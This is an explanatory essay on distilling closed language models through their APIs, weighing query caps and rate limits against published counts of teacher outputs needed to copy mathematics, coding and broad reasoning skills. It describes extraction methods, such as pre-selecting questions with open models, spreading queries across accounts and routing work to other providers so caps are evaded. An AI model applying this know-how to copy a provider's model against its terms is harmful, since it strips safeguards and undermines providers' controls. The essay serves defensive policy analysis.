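# Query budgets and rate limits as a defence against distilling a closed model's capabilities

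## What is distillation through an API, and what does a query cap limit?

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. AI companies routinely do this with their own models. Google distils its cheap and fast Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, as the policy researcher Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee. The practice becomes contentious when an outsider distils a closed model against the provider's terms. A closed model is one whose weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) the provider keeps private. Outsiders reach it through an API, an interface that lets their programs send text to the model and receive text back. A query cap limits how much one person or organisation may use the model in total.

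Suppose a university group wants to make a small open model, whose weights anyone can download, better at physics. The group writes 1,000 problems, sends each one to a closed model, and saves the answers. Each problem and its answer make up one exchange. The group then trains the open model on these exchanges, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Training goes through each saved answer token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and adjusts the open model's weights to make the answer's next token a little more probable. Once the group has saved the answers, it no longer needs the closed model, so the provider can interfere only while the group is still asking questions.

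*Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) describes a real pipeline not much bigger than this. The experimenters saved 4,000 training answers from a teacher and fine-tuned the student on them with low-rank adaptation, which takes little compute because it freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The student had no access to the teacher's weights, internal states or output probabilities.

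### Matching probabilities and imitating text

Those missing probabilities were the whole point of the original technique. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained small networks on the full list of probabilities that a larger network assigned to the possible answers. An image classifier looking at a BMW gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck", but one many times larger than it gives to "carrot", and ratios like these carry a good deal of information about how the classifier generalises. To make the small probabilities count in training, the method flattens the distribution with a temperature:

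$$q_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the network's raw score for answer $i$, $q_i$ is the resulting probability, and $T$ is the temperature, normally 1; a higher $T$ gives a flatter distribution. On a standard test of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors and a smaller one trained the ordinary way made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's softened (higher-$T$) probabilities. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. After a correction to a single bias term, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because it had learned enough about what a 3 looks like from the large network's probabilities for the other digits.

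A language model makes a choice of this kind at every token, so the loss (the quantity that training drives down) becomes a sum over positions. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, wrote it out for translation models:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}}=-\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{k=1}^{|V|} q(t_j=k\mid s,t_{<j})\,\log p(t_j=k\mid s,t_{<j})$$

In this formula, $s$ is the prompt, $t_1,\dots,t_J$ are the tokens of the training answer, and $t_{<j}$ are the tokens before position $j$. The vocabulary $V$ contains $|V|$ tokens. At position $j$, the teacher gives token $k$ probability $q$ and the student gives it probability $p$. The loss is lowest when the two distributions agree at every position.

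Text from an API supports only a reduced version:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}=-\sum_{j=1}^{J}\log p(\hat t_j\mid s,\hat t_{<j})$$

where $\hat t_1,\dots,\hat t_J$ is the answer that the teacher actually wrote. The inner sum has gone. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, seeing only the text amounts to replacing $q$ with a distribution that puts all its weight on the token received, and what remains is ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

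The difference matters for a query cap because it changes how much the student can learn from each query. Suppose that at some point in an answer the teacher gives "therefore" a probability of 70%, "so" 20% and "hence" 10%. Under the full loss the student gets all three numbers, while under the text loss it gets one word, probably "therefore", and training pushes it towards using that word every time. Someone could estimate the 70–20–10 split by sending the same prompt a hundred times, but that would take a hundred queries to learn roughly what one row of probabilities would have shown. Hinton and colleagues observed that a student trained on soft probabilities can often manage with much less data, so a provider that withholds them makes its query cap more restrictive.

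Classic distillation is mostly not possible with the strongest closed models. It needs the teacher's full distribution over next tokens and a shared tokenizer, the scheme that cuts text into tokens, and according to *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) those models usually provide neither. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* goes further and calls the technical form of distillation impossible through an API. Training on the teacher's text has another drawback, because the text mixes the teacher's decisions with its phrasing and a small student uses part of its training to learn the phrasing.

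A student model can still learn a lot from text alone. In Kim and Rush's translation experiments, students trained on the teacher's written output beat students trained on its token probabilities for English to German and did about as well for Thai to English. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compared several ways of using one teacher to train a student of 4 billion parameters, with four sets of competition mathematics problems. The student's average score started at 15.6% and rose only to 17.3% with plain imitation of saved answers. Scoring the student's own attempts with the teacher's token probabilities brought the average to 32.8%. The best method reached 45.9% using only text. It used four teacher answers to build a marking scheme of 4 to 12 items, then trained the student on how well its attempts met the scheme. The teacher scored 56.5%. These results cover one small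 student in one subject, and the ranking may not carry over, but they suggest that a capped supply of text can teach a student more than plain imitation does.

### Other jobs for a teacher

The marking scheme is an example of something wider. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, notes that model output now feeds nearly every stage of training after the first, from writing prompts to checking answers. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, sorts the uses by where they enter the process. Answers and worked reasoning serve as text to imitate, although most closed models now hide the reasoning. Three other uses involve little or no imitation:

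- Writing training problems. The teacher invents tasks, and the student practises on them by reinforcement learning, in which it makes many attempts and training reinforces the ones that score well. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes companies trying to generate tens of thousands of such tasks.
- Cleaning data. The teacher reads existing material and throws out duplicates, errors and junk. In the view of Interconnects, most distillation is fairly benign work of this sort, in which a developer spends many tokens to refine a few good ones.
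- Grading. The teacher marks the student's attempts, and the marks become the reward. Checking a sum takes no great ability, as CNAS points out, but judging whether someone has correctly converted a whole codebase to another language takes a strong model.

These jobs differ widely in how many requests they make and how many tokens they use. A reinforcement learning run with 1,000 problems and 16 attempts at each needs 16,000 grades for a single pass. If each grade is a verdict of 10 tokens, the teacher writes 160,000 tokens, fewer than the physics group's 1,000 answers would contain at 200 tokens each. A cap on requests would therefore stop the grading run early, while a cap on the tokens the teacher writes would barely affect it. In data cleaning, the inputs are enormous, but each output may be no longer than "keep" or "discard".

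### What a limit can count

API customers mostly meet rate limits, which cap use per minute or per day. OpenAI's *Rate limits* lists caps on requests and tokens over both periods, and whichever cap a customer reaches first applies. Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API* lists separate per-minute caps on requests, input tokens and output tokens. Both companies apply the limits to a whole organisation, so colleagues on one account share an allowance. OpenAI says its limits are meant to prevent abuse that could disrupt the service, keep access fair and manage server load, but does not list preventing copying as a reason.

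A rate limit restricts how fast a user can send queries but does not cap the total. OWASP's *Input threats*, guidance from a software security non-profit, gives the example of an attack that needs 10,000 interactions, which would take about 167 hours, or seven days, at one a minute. Commercial limits are much looser. OpenAI's lowest paid tier allows 5,000 requests and 1,000,000 tokens a minute for its flagship model, so 10,000 requests of 200 tokens each would take two minutes.

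A query cap limits the total number of requests or tokens over a whole project. HITRUST, which publishes security requirements for organisations, lists the total number of calls and their rate as separate things to limit, but its total covers a set period and then resets. The nearest equivalent at OpenAI is a monthly spending limit, which is $500 on the lowest paid tier. It restricts bulk collection far more than the per-minute limits do. An organisation using a million tokens a minute without pause would use 1.44 billion in a day, and would reach the $500 limit within that day unless tokens cost less than about 35 cents a million. But the limit resets every month, and it rises automatically to $200,000 a month once the customer has bought $500 of credit in total.

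Another defence is to limit what researchers can take out rather than how many queries they run. In a controlled research environment, a secured system where approved outsiders study a closed model, researchers might run many queries but take out only what a reviewer has approved, such as tables of scores and a few transcripts. Text that stays inside the environment can't be used to train a student model outside it. The unit used to measure exports still has to be chosen carefully, because 16,000 grades fit in a small file. If the environment allows fine-tuning, a student trained inside it also counts as an output.

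Counting requests is the easiest way to enforce any limit, but it gives the least information about how much text has been exchanged. The table compares a thousand units of each of three kinds of work.

| Work | Requests | Tokens per unit | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 1,000 | 200 | 200,000 |
| Long reasoned answers | 1,000 | 10,000–25,000 | 10–25 million |
| Agent sessions | about 20,000 | about 1 million | about 1 billion |

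The middle row uses the range that Interconnects assumed per exchange when estimating the size of reported campaigns. The last row is based on *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026), which logged robot agents, programs in which a model acts one step at a time and sees the result of each. Four episodes of 18 to 24 model calls used between 0.92 and 1.43 million tokens each. From the top row to the bottom, requests increase 20-fold and tokens 5,000-fold. A cap of 1,000 requests would allow the whole first job and about 50 sessions of the last.

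Counting total tokens errs in the opposite direction, because most of an agent's tokens are old text that the model reads again. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured eight models on 500 software repair tasks and found that the agents used over 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary coding chat, chiefly because each step feeds the entire history back in. Suppose a session has 20 calls, and each call adds 5,000 tokens to the history, 500 of them written by the teacher. The first call handles 5,000 tokens, the second 10,000 and the last 100,000, for a total of 1.05 million, of which the teacher wrote 10,000. A student that learns by imitation trains on those 10,000, so a cap on output tokens tracks the risk better than a cap on total tokens. An output cap still does little to limit grading, where the teacher scores the student's answers in a few tokens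 each, which is a reason to count requests as well.

Token budgets are also hard to plan for. Bai and colleagues found that repeated runs of one task typically differed about twofold in token use, but could differ up to thirtyfold. They also found that models' forecasts of their own token use were too low. In the robot experiments, an agent that acted by writing code did the same four tasks with a fifth of the tokens. Two honest researchers with the same question could therefore need very different token budgets.

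### Why cap researchers, and to what end

Academics distil closed models all the time as part of their research, as Toner told the senators, and outside testing can find dangerous abilities that a company has missed. Providers still have reasons to cap researchers' queries. According to CNAS, helping a competitor costs a developer more than the API revenue brings in. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body of leading AI developers, warns that a student can acquire a teacher's abilities without its safeguards, and that how capable the student becomes depends partly on how many outputs its makers obtain. The reason most specific to researchers is that fraudsters pose as them. Anthropic lists educational accounts, security research programmes and startup schemes as the routes that fraudsters most commonly exploit. A cap limits the loss from an account whose owner is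 not who they claim to be, or whose password someone has stolen.

How low a query cap should be depends on what it is meant to prevent. To stop anyone copying a single skill, the cap must be lower than the number of outputs needed to teach it, which may be small. OWASP says the number of queries needed to replicate a model is proportional to the diversity of its inputs, and a narrow skill has less varied inputs. A cap meant to stop any one account from copying coding, mathematics and general conversation together can be much higher.

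The third possible goal, a more modest one, is to make copying more expensive and easier to notice. The cap only has to be low enough that a copier must either wait or spread the work over several accounts, and spreading it leaves traces. In one campaign, Anthropic noticed identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and synchronised timing across accounts. OWASP likewise treats rate limits as a way to slow attackers down and allow time for detection, and recommends logging every breach of the limit. When a named researcher reaches the cap, someone then asks what the queries are for. OpenAI similarly suggests that businesses building on its models consider "a hard cap or a manual review process" for users who exceed their limit.

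## How few outputs are enough to copy a narrow skill?

About 1,000 worked solutions can bring a good open model most of the way to its teacher in competition mathematics. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed this in *s1* by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions. Each question came with an answer and a reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, from an experimental reasoning version of Google's Gemini. Training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 7 chip-hours. The main test was AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard problems from an American school competition. Qwen's score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, compared with 60.0% for Gemini.

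The student then solved two more problems, raising its score to 56.7%, with no further text from Gemini. When it began to end its reasoning early, the experimenters blocked the end marker and added "Wait", which could lead it to recheck its work.

### Results with 500 to 17,000 examples

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, trained the same student on 817 problems and raised its AIME score from 16.5% to 57.1%. The solutions came from official answer keys, human experts and several models, and the researchers selected the best with filtering rules and a language model's help, so the result doesn't measure how well a student can copy a single teacher. A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer. DeepSeek's open reasoning model R1 wrote solutions to 500 past AIME problems, and a student trained on them reached 51.5%, compared with R1's own reported score of 79.8%.

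These are small amounts of text. Ye and colleagues cut off training examples at 16,384 tokens, so all 817 contain at most 13.4 million tokens. A user could collect that many in under 15 minutes at the million tokens a minute that OpenAI allows on its lowest paid tier.

Two other projects used about 17,000 examples each. *Sky-T1* (2025), from the NovaSky group at the University of California, Berkeley, used QwQ-32B-Preview as the teacher, an open reasoning model no bigger than the student. Training took 19 hours on eight H100s and cost about $450. (At the same price per GPU-hour, the *s1* run would have cost roughly $20.) The student's AIME score rose from 16.7% to 43.3%, compared with 50.0% for the teacher. Its score on medium-difficulty programming problems rose from 40.8% to 56.8%, slightly above the teacher's 56.3%. Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke-Stratos* (2025) repeated the method with R1 as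 the teacher and reached 63.3% on AIME. Generating its dataset took an hour and a half.

The mathematics may not have needed all 17,000 examples. NovaSky had already reached 43.3% on AIME in an earlier run with 3,000 to 4,000 mathematics problems. Adding programming examples then lowered the score to 36.7%, and the team had to add harder problems of both kinds to restore it. The student seems mainly to have gained a second skill from the larger dataset. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025), the academic paper that followed, found that 7,000 examples from QwQ worked about as well as 17,000. More examples did help when the teacher was R1. About 16,000 raised the student's average across several tests from 54.2% to 69.4%, and the average kept rising as the set grew towards 64,000.

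Small differences between these scores mean little. With 30 problems, each one is worth 3.3 percentage points, and a model that solves half of such problems on average has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{30}}\approx 9\text{ points}$$

The published scores vary about as much as this suggests. Li and colleagues trained on Bespoke Labs' public dataset and got 56.7%, where Bespoke Labs had got 63.3%. The untrained student scored 26.7% in one project and about 16.5% in the others. QwQ itself scored 50.0% in NovaSky's tests and 33.3% in those of Li and colleagues. So there is no good reason to rank 817 examples above 1,000. The large improvement over the untrained student is much better supported, since several groups found it with different training sets and it also appears on other tests. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, NovaSky's student rose from 45.5% to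 56.8%.

### Examples kept and examples queried

Muennighoff and colleagues trained on only 1,000 examples, but they sent Gemini 59,029 questions to get them, and a query cap applies to the number sent. They discarded failed and badly formatted responses, then removed every question that either of two Qwen models could solve unaided, which left about 24,500. From these they drew 1,000 spread over 50 subject areas, favouring questions with long reasoning traces. Fewer than 2% of the answers they requested ended up in the training set, and a cap of 10,000 queries would have stopped the collection about a sixth of the way through.

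The discarded answers were useful because they allowed a better thousand to be selected. A student trained on 1,000 examples drawn at random from the pool scored 36.7% on AIME, four problems fewer than with the selected thousand. A student trained on the whole pool scored 53.3%, one problem more than with the selected thousand, but its training took 394 chip-hours instead of 7. Selection therefore mostly saves computing time for someone who already has all 59,029 answers. It saves queries only if the questions are selected before they are sent to the model.

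Much of it can. Whether a question is too easy depends on the question and the student, so an open model can settle that for free. Ye and colleagues began with tens of millions of problems and threw out those that a small open mathematics model could solve in a few attempts, then those that stronger reasoning models solved too often. The steps that really do need the teacher's text are checking its answers and comparing its traces. If a copier wants $K$ examples, the number of queries is roughly

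$$Q=\frac{K}{a\,b}$$

where $a$ is the fraction of answers that pass the check and $b$ is the fraction of those that the later selection keeps. Bespoke Labs reported that NovaSky's automatic checker retained only 25% of mathematics solutions, because it often failed to find the answer in a correct one. A better checker retained 73%. With all other selection done in advance, so that $b=1$, a set of 1,000 examples would take 4,000 queries with the first checker and about 1,400 with the second. In the *s1* collection $ab$ was about 0.017.

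Whoever copies a skill first also does most of the work of selecting questions. Muennighoff and colleagues later sent their chosen 1,000 questions to R1, and a student trained on R1's traces scored 56.7%. Questions picked with the help of one teacher worked with another, and the list is public. Anyone who wants to copy the same skill from a newer model can reuse the list and make 1,000 queries.

A query cap set by the teacher's provider doesn't limit the parts of the work done with another company's model. NovaSky used GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, to rewrite QwQ's traces in a tidier format, and Bespoke Labs used the same model to check answers.

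### Drawing out an ability or teaching a new one

Ye and colleagues argue that such small sets work because the student already learned the mathematics in pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. On their account, the examples show the student how to use that knowledge by working at length, checking steps and abandoning dead ends. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) explains the *s1* result in the same way. After Li and colleagues trained a student on about 4,600 long traces, the average length of its AIME answers grew from 825 tokens to 15,902.

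If this account is right, the form of the examples should matter more than the facts in them. Li and colleagues tested this by damaging the reasoning traces before training a student model on them. They started with 4,618 correct traces from QwQ and averaged the student's scores on four mathematics tests.

| Traces used for training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 56.7% |
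| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces that reach a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| Half of all digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All reasoning steps deleted, final solution kept | 49.5% |
| All steps swapped for steps from other problems | 44.5% |

Traces with wrong answers preserved about two-thirds of the gain, while shuffling eliminated it. A trace with a wrong answer may still contain many good steps, so the test with random digits is harsher, and even there the student tolerated many of them. A copier can therefore skip some of the answer checking, which pushes $a$ in the formula towards 1. However, a student trained on the written-up solutions alone, without the reasoning, did worse than one with no training. The low numbers in this section therefore apply to teachers whose reasoning the copier can see, or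 can replace with something as useful.

A weaker student scored much lower after training on the same data. When Ye and colleagues trained Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size, on their 817 examples, it scored 10.0% on AIME, against 57.1% for the newer model. They attribute the difference to the newer model's richer pre-training in mathematics and code. The comparison would be stronger with the older model's score before training, since 10.0% might still be a sizeable improvement.

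Bespoke Labs' results allow a cleaner comparison, because DeepSeek had also distilled R1 into Qwen models, using 800,000 examples. At 32 billion parameters, Bespoke Labs measured 66.7% on AIME for DeepSeek's student and 63.3% for its own, a difference of one problem, although its own student was trained on 47 times fewer examples. At 7 billion parameters, the scores were 43.3% and 20.0%. Some of that gap arose because DeepSeek's smaller student started from a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if large models already have the skill and need relatively few examples to bring it out, while small models still have to learn it. NovaSky had also seen only modest improvements at 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the smaller models often generated repetitive text.

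A stronger teacher may not help a small student. NovaSky's *Unlocking the Potential of Reinforcement Learning in Improving Reasoning Models* describes a 7-billion-parameter student that learned more from 5,000 traces by another 7-billion-parameter model than from 5,000 by QwQ, a stronger model.

The most direct way to find out what a student already knows is to let it try each problem many times. If it succeeds on one attempt in ten, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is

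$$1-(1-0.1)^8\approx 57\%$$

Li and colleagues compared trained students, given one attempt per problem, with untrained students given several and scored on their best. On olympiad problems, the trained students did about as well in one attempt as the untrained ones did in 2 to 16. Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model from Meta, solved fewer than 10% of the problems even with eight attempts, and training hardly improved it. An untrained student's success rate over repeated attempts therefore roughly predicts how well it can do after training on a small dataset.

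There is evidence that teachers also give students new abilities. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained students from several model families by distillation, by reinforcement learning, or by distillation followed by reinforcement learning, using the same questions each time. Distillation did more than reinforcement learning to raise the share of problems a student could solve at least once in many attempts. If distillation only made existing abilities more reliable, that share should barely change. The result isn't conclusive, because imitating a teacher also makes a student's attempts more varied, and varied attempts are more likely to include a correct answer by luck.

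| Student | Untrained | Distillation | Reinforcement learning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2% | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 21.5% |

These are averages over three mathematics tests. The Llama model went from almost nothing to 24.3% by reinforcement learning without any teacher outputs, so much of what distillation gave it must have been within its reach already. But combining distillation with reinforcement learning did best in all three cases, and the teacher's contribution was larger for the two weaker students. The teacher's outputs can therefore serve as a starting point from which the student improves by reinforcement learning, which needs no further queries. These experiments did not measure how few outputs would be enough if the copier planned to continue this way, but the counts from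 fine-tuning alone are probably higher than a copier with a large computing budget would need.

There is a strong case that training on a small set of outputs draws out existing ability in contest mathematics for 32-billion-parameter models, but I wouldn't confidently extend that conclusion further. The same numbers don't apply to skills that open models lack.

### Coding agents

More recent work has tried training software agents on small datasets. The usual test is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from public code repositories. For each one, the agent must change the code so that hidden tests pass. The training examples are trajectories, which record every command in an agent's session and its result.

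SWE-Gym, a collection of repair tasks, gave an early sign that a few outputs could be enough. According to *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026), fewer than 500 successful trajectories raised a 32-billion-parameter student's score by 14 points. The CodeArts Model Team (2026), in *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs*, used 752 Python trajectories to raise a 30-billion-parameter student's score from 26.6% to 43.4%. Their method scores the segments of each session and trains only on those that seem useful. Standard filtering by success or failure gave 34.4%. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) used the known correct fix to judge which sessions had gathered the right information, and with 1,800 trajectories it also beat standard filtering, by up to 10.8 points.

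Stronger students gained less. Two models of more than 200 billion parameters, which already scored 66.8% and 73.8%, improved by about two points each with the CodeArts data. One of them, GLM-4.7, improved far more in ArkTS, Huawei's programming language for phone apps, which has little public code to learn from. The share of its ArkTS projects that compiled rose from 42.8% to 61.3% after it was trained on 924 ArkTS examples. Most of its earlier errors had come from breaking ArkTS's rules, particularly by using a kind of loosely defined variable that the closely related TypeScript permits. The model could already program, but it seems to have learned some of ArkTS's rules from the examples.

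Counting trajectories makes these datasets look smaller than they are. In *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter student trained on 704 trajectories beat its rivals on every test but one, where it lost to a student trained on 3,321. The second student had 4.7 times as many trajectories but only about twice as many tokens, because the 704 were two to three times as long on average. Each trajectory can also take many requests. *SWE-Next* (2026) collected 3,700 selected trajectories of at most 40 steps each from two closed models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini. If every step is one request, those trajectories took up to 148,000 requests, not counting the discarded sessions.

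The direction of the agent results is consistent across groups, and better filtering helped wherever anyone compared it with standard filtering. I would put less weight on any particular number, because the teams used different students and different agent software. *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* also points out that the best-known earlier projects never varied quality and quantity systematically at small scale. High scores from older students have taken much more data. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, brought a model from the Qwen2.5-Coder series to 62.2% using 313,000 trajectories from an open teacher. That is still far fewer than the 1.2 million prompts that Lambert gives for one general reasoning dataset.

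### Classification and question answering

Research on copying models through an API is older than chatbots, and the early targets were much simpler. Tramèr and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that some could be copied exactly. A logistic regression classifier with $d$ input features returns a probability $p$ that satisfies

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=w\cdot x+b$$

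The attacker chooses $x$ and reads off $p$, so each query yields one linear equation in the $d+1$ unknowns $w$ and $b$. With 20 features, 21 suitably chosen queries recover the whole model.

Language models have far too many weights for this, so later attackers settled for imitation. In *Thieves on Sesame Street!*, Krishna and colleagues (2019) attacked classifiers and question-answering systems built on BERT, an early open language model from Google. They used roughly 88,000 queries to copy a reading comprehension system that scored about 91 out of 100, and the copy scored about 86. Even random strings of words, with questions made from words in the same string, produced a copy that scored about 79. The attack cost at most a few hundred dollars. It relied on the attacker also starting from BERT, so it is an early case of a copy getting most of its ability from pre-training and only the last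 part from the victim.

Studies of this kind also measure agreement, the share of inputs on which the student and teacher give the same answer, but the reasoning experiments above mostly leave it out. Similar scores don't guarantee high agreement. Gemini solved 18 of the 30 AIME problems and the *s1* student solved 15, so they might have given the same answer to as many as 27 problems or as few as 3. A student that achieves a high share of its teacher's score has acquired a comparable skill, which is usually what a provider worries about, but it doesn't necessarily behave like the teacher.

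The share of the teacher's score also overstates the effect of training on students that already scored well. The table therefore adds the share of the original gap that training closed, $(s_1-s_0)/(t-s_0)$, where $s_0$ and $s_1$ are the student's scores before and after training and $t$ is the teacher's score. The table omits the agent experiments because their results are measured against the untrained student, not a teacher. All mathematics rows use AIME 2024, so differences of a few points between them are within the noise.

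| Skill | Source | Student | Outputs trained on | Outputs requested | Share of teacher's score | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Muennighoff and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 32B | 1,000 (Gemini) | 59,029 | 83% | 70% |
| Mathematics | Muennighoff and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 32B | 1,000 (R1) | 1,000, with questions already chosen | 71% | 56% |
| Mathematics | Ye and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 32B | 500 (R1) | 500 or more | 65% | 55% |
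| Mathematics | NovaSky | Qwen2.5, 32B | 17,000, mixed subjects (QwQ) | More than 17,000 | 87% | 80% |
| Mathematics | Bespoke Labs | Qwen2.5, 32B | 17,000, mixed subjects (R1) | More than 17,000 | 79% | 74% |
| Mathematics | Bespoke Labs | Qwen2.5, 7B | 17,000, mixed subjects (R1) | More than 17,000 | 25% | 14% |
| Programming, medium difficulty | NovaSky | Qwen2.5, 32B | 17,000, mixed subjects (QwQ) | More than 17,000 | 101% | 103% |
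| Reading comprehension | Krishna and colleagues | BERT | About 88,000 | About 88,000 | About 95% | – |

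## How many outputs does copying a broad range of abilities take?

The best-documented attempts to copy a reasoning model's abilities in several subjects at once used about a million examples each, whereas copying ability in contest mathematics alone can take about a thousand. Most of the million examples included a long reasoning trace, so each set came to billions of tokens. The teachers were open models, so the developers could collect as many examples as they could afford, and they may have collected more than the student models needed.

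### Datasets of about a million examples

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek trained its six distilled models on 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in all. DeepSeek's count is a better guide than the estimate of 6.4 billion tokens that CNAS cites from the research group Epoch AI. DeepSeek generated more tokens than it kept, because it sampled several answers to each reasoning problem and discarded the wrong ones. Creating the data took about 5,000 chip-hours, which DeepSeek values at $10,000.

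The 32-billion-parameter student came fairly close to its teacher, R1. It scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 79.8% for R1, and 62.1% on GPQA, where R1 scored 71.5%. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, the student scored 57.2% and R1 scored 65.9%.

But the dataset was narrower than its size suggests. Mathematics and code made up three-quarters of the examples and 92% of the tokens. General material, such as creative writing and factual questions, made up 22% of the examples but only 6% of the tokens. The effect is visible in a wider set of tests in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a model whose weights, training data and code are all public. The table compares DeepSeek's student with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, Alibaba's chat version of the same base model, and with Olmo 3.1 Think, which is about the same size.

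| Test | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Qwen 32B distilled from R1 | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 15.7 | 70.3 | 80.6 |
| LiveCodeBench v3 (programming) | 49.9 | 79.5 | 83.3 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 24.1 | 69.4 | 80.1 |
| GPQA (science) | 44.6 | 61.8 | 57.5 |
| PopQA (obscure facts) | 28.0 | 26.7 | 30.9 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.7 | 23.8 | 68.1 |
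| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 81.9 | 26.2 | 69.1 |

The distilled student far outscored Alibaba's version in reasoning but did worse at chat and following instructions. DeepSeek had started from the base model, before Alibaba's chat training, so the student probably never acquired those skills. R1 had them, and scored 87.6% on the same chat test in DeepSeek's own evaluation. So 800,000 examples were enough to transfer much of R1's reasoning, but this mixture didn't transfer everything R1 could do.

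Olmo's developers aimed for a wider range of abilities. Their fine-tuning data covers instruction following and general conversation as well as mathematics and code. After fine-tuning, they also trained the model to prefer better answers over worse ones and used reinforcement learning, so collected outputs alone can't account for Olmo's higher scores in the bottom rows.

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) built a larger dataset, OpenThoughts3, to train a much smaller student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It contains 1.2 million examples (850,000 in mathematics, 250,000 in code and 100,000 in science), with answers generated by QwQ-32B. Lambert estimates the dataset's size at roughly 10 billion tokens, but the reasoning traces in a sample of 12,000 examples averaged 11,600 tokens, which would make the total about 14 billion.

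Lambert lists the dataset as 1.2 million prompts, but it contains 16 answers to each question, so there are only about 75,000 different questions. A cap on requests would still count all 1.2 million, though a provider might notice the same question arriving 16 times.

### How scores rise with more data

Guha and colleagues also trained the same student on only 100,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, which shows how much the other 1.1 million added. The last column gives the share of the total improvement that 100,000 examples produced.

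| Test | Untrained | 100,000 examples | 1.2 million examples | Share of gain at 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 70.8 | 89.0 | 90.0 | 95% |
| GPQA | 24.6 | 51.0 | 53.7 | 91% |
| AMC 2023 | 53.0 | 86.8 | 93.5 | 83% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.0 | 54.3 | 69.0 | 73% |
| AIME 2025 | 8.0 | 41.0 | 53.3 | 73% |
| LiveCodeBench (2023–24 problems) | 36.2 | 43.7 | 64.5 | 27% |

On the easier mathematics tests, MATH-500 and AMC, the curve flattened because the student already answered most of the problems correctly. It also nearly flattened in science, but at a much lower score. AIME scores were still climbing, though 12 times as much data raised them by only about 12 to 15 points. In programming, nearly three-quarters of the improvement came after the first 100,000 examples. A cap of 100,000 outputs would therefore have reduced this student's science score only slightly, but its programming score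 by a large amount.

More data didn't raise the student's score on one test. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by subject experts, it scored 12.7% before training and 10.2% after 1.2 million examples. The other curves also had dips and jumps that repeated training runs didn't fully explain, so a smooth line through them would suggest more precision than the data support.

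A better recipe can also cut the number of outputs needed for a given score about tenfold, without any change in the student. An earlier version of the dataset, with 114,000 examples from R1, brought the same student to only 29.3% on AIME 2024. The team then ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments, typically with 31,600 examples each, to find better questions and a better teacher. With the resulting recipe, 100,000 examples did about as well in mathematics and science as a million had in the previous version, but worse in programming.

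Some findings from those experiments make collection cheaper. Questions from the best one or two sources worked better than a mixture of 16, and throwing out wrong answers brought no significant benefit, so a copier could keep almost every answer it paid for. Choosing the questions took many queries, but these went to a different model. The team had GPT-4.1-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, answer 3 million mathematics questions, then kept the questions with the longest answers. GPT-4.1-mini therefore handled more mathematics requests than the teacher did, and a cap on queries to the teacher wouldn't have limited them.

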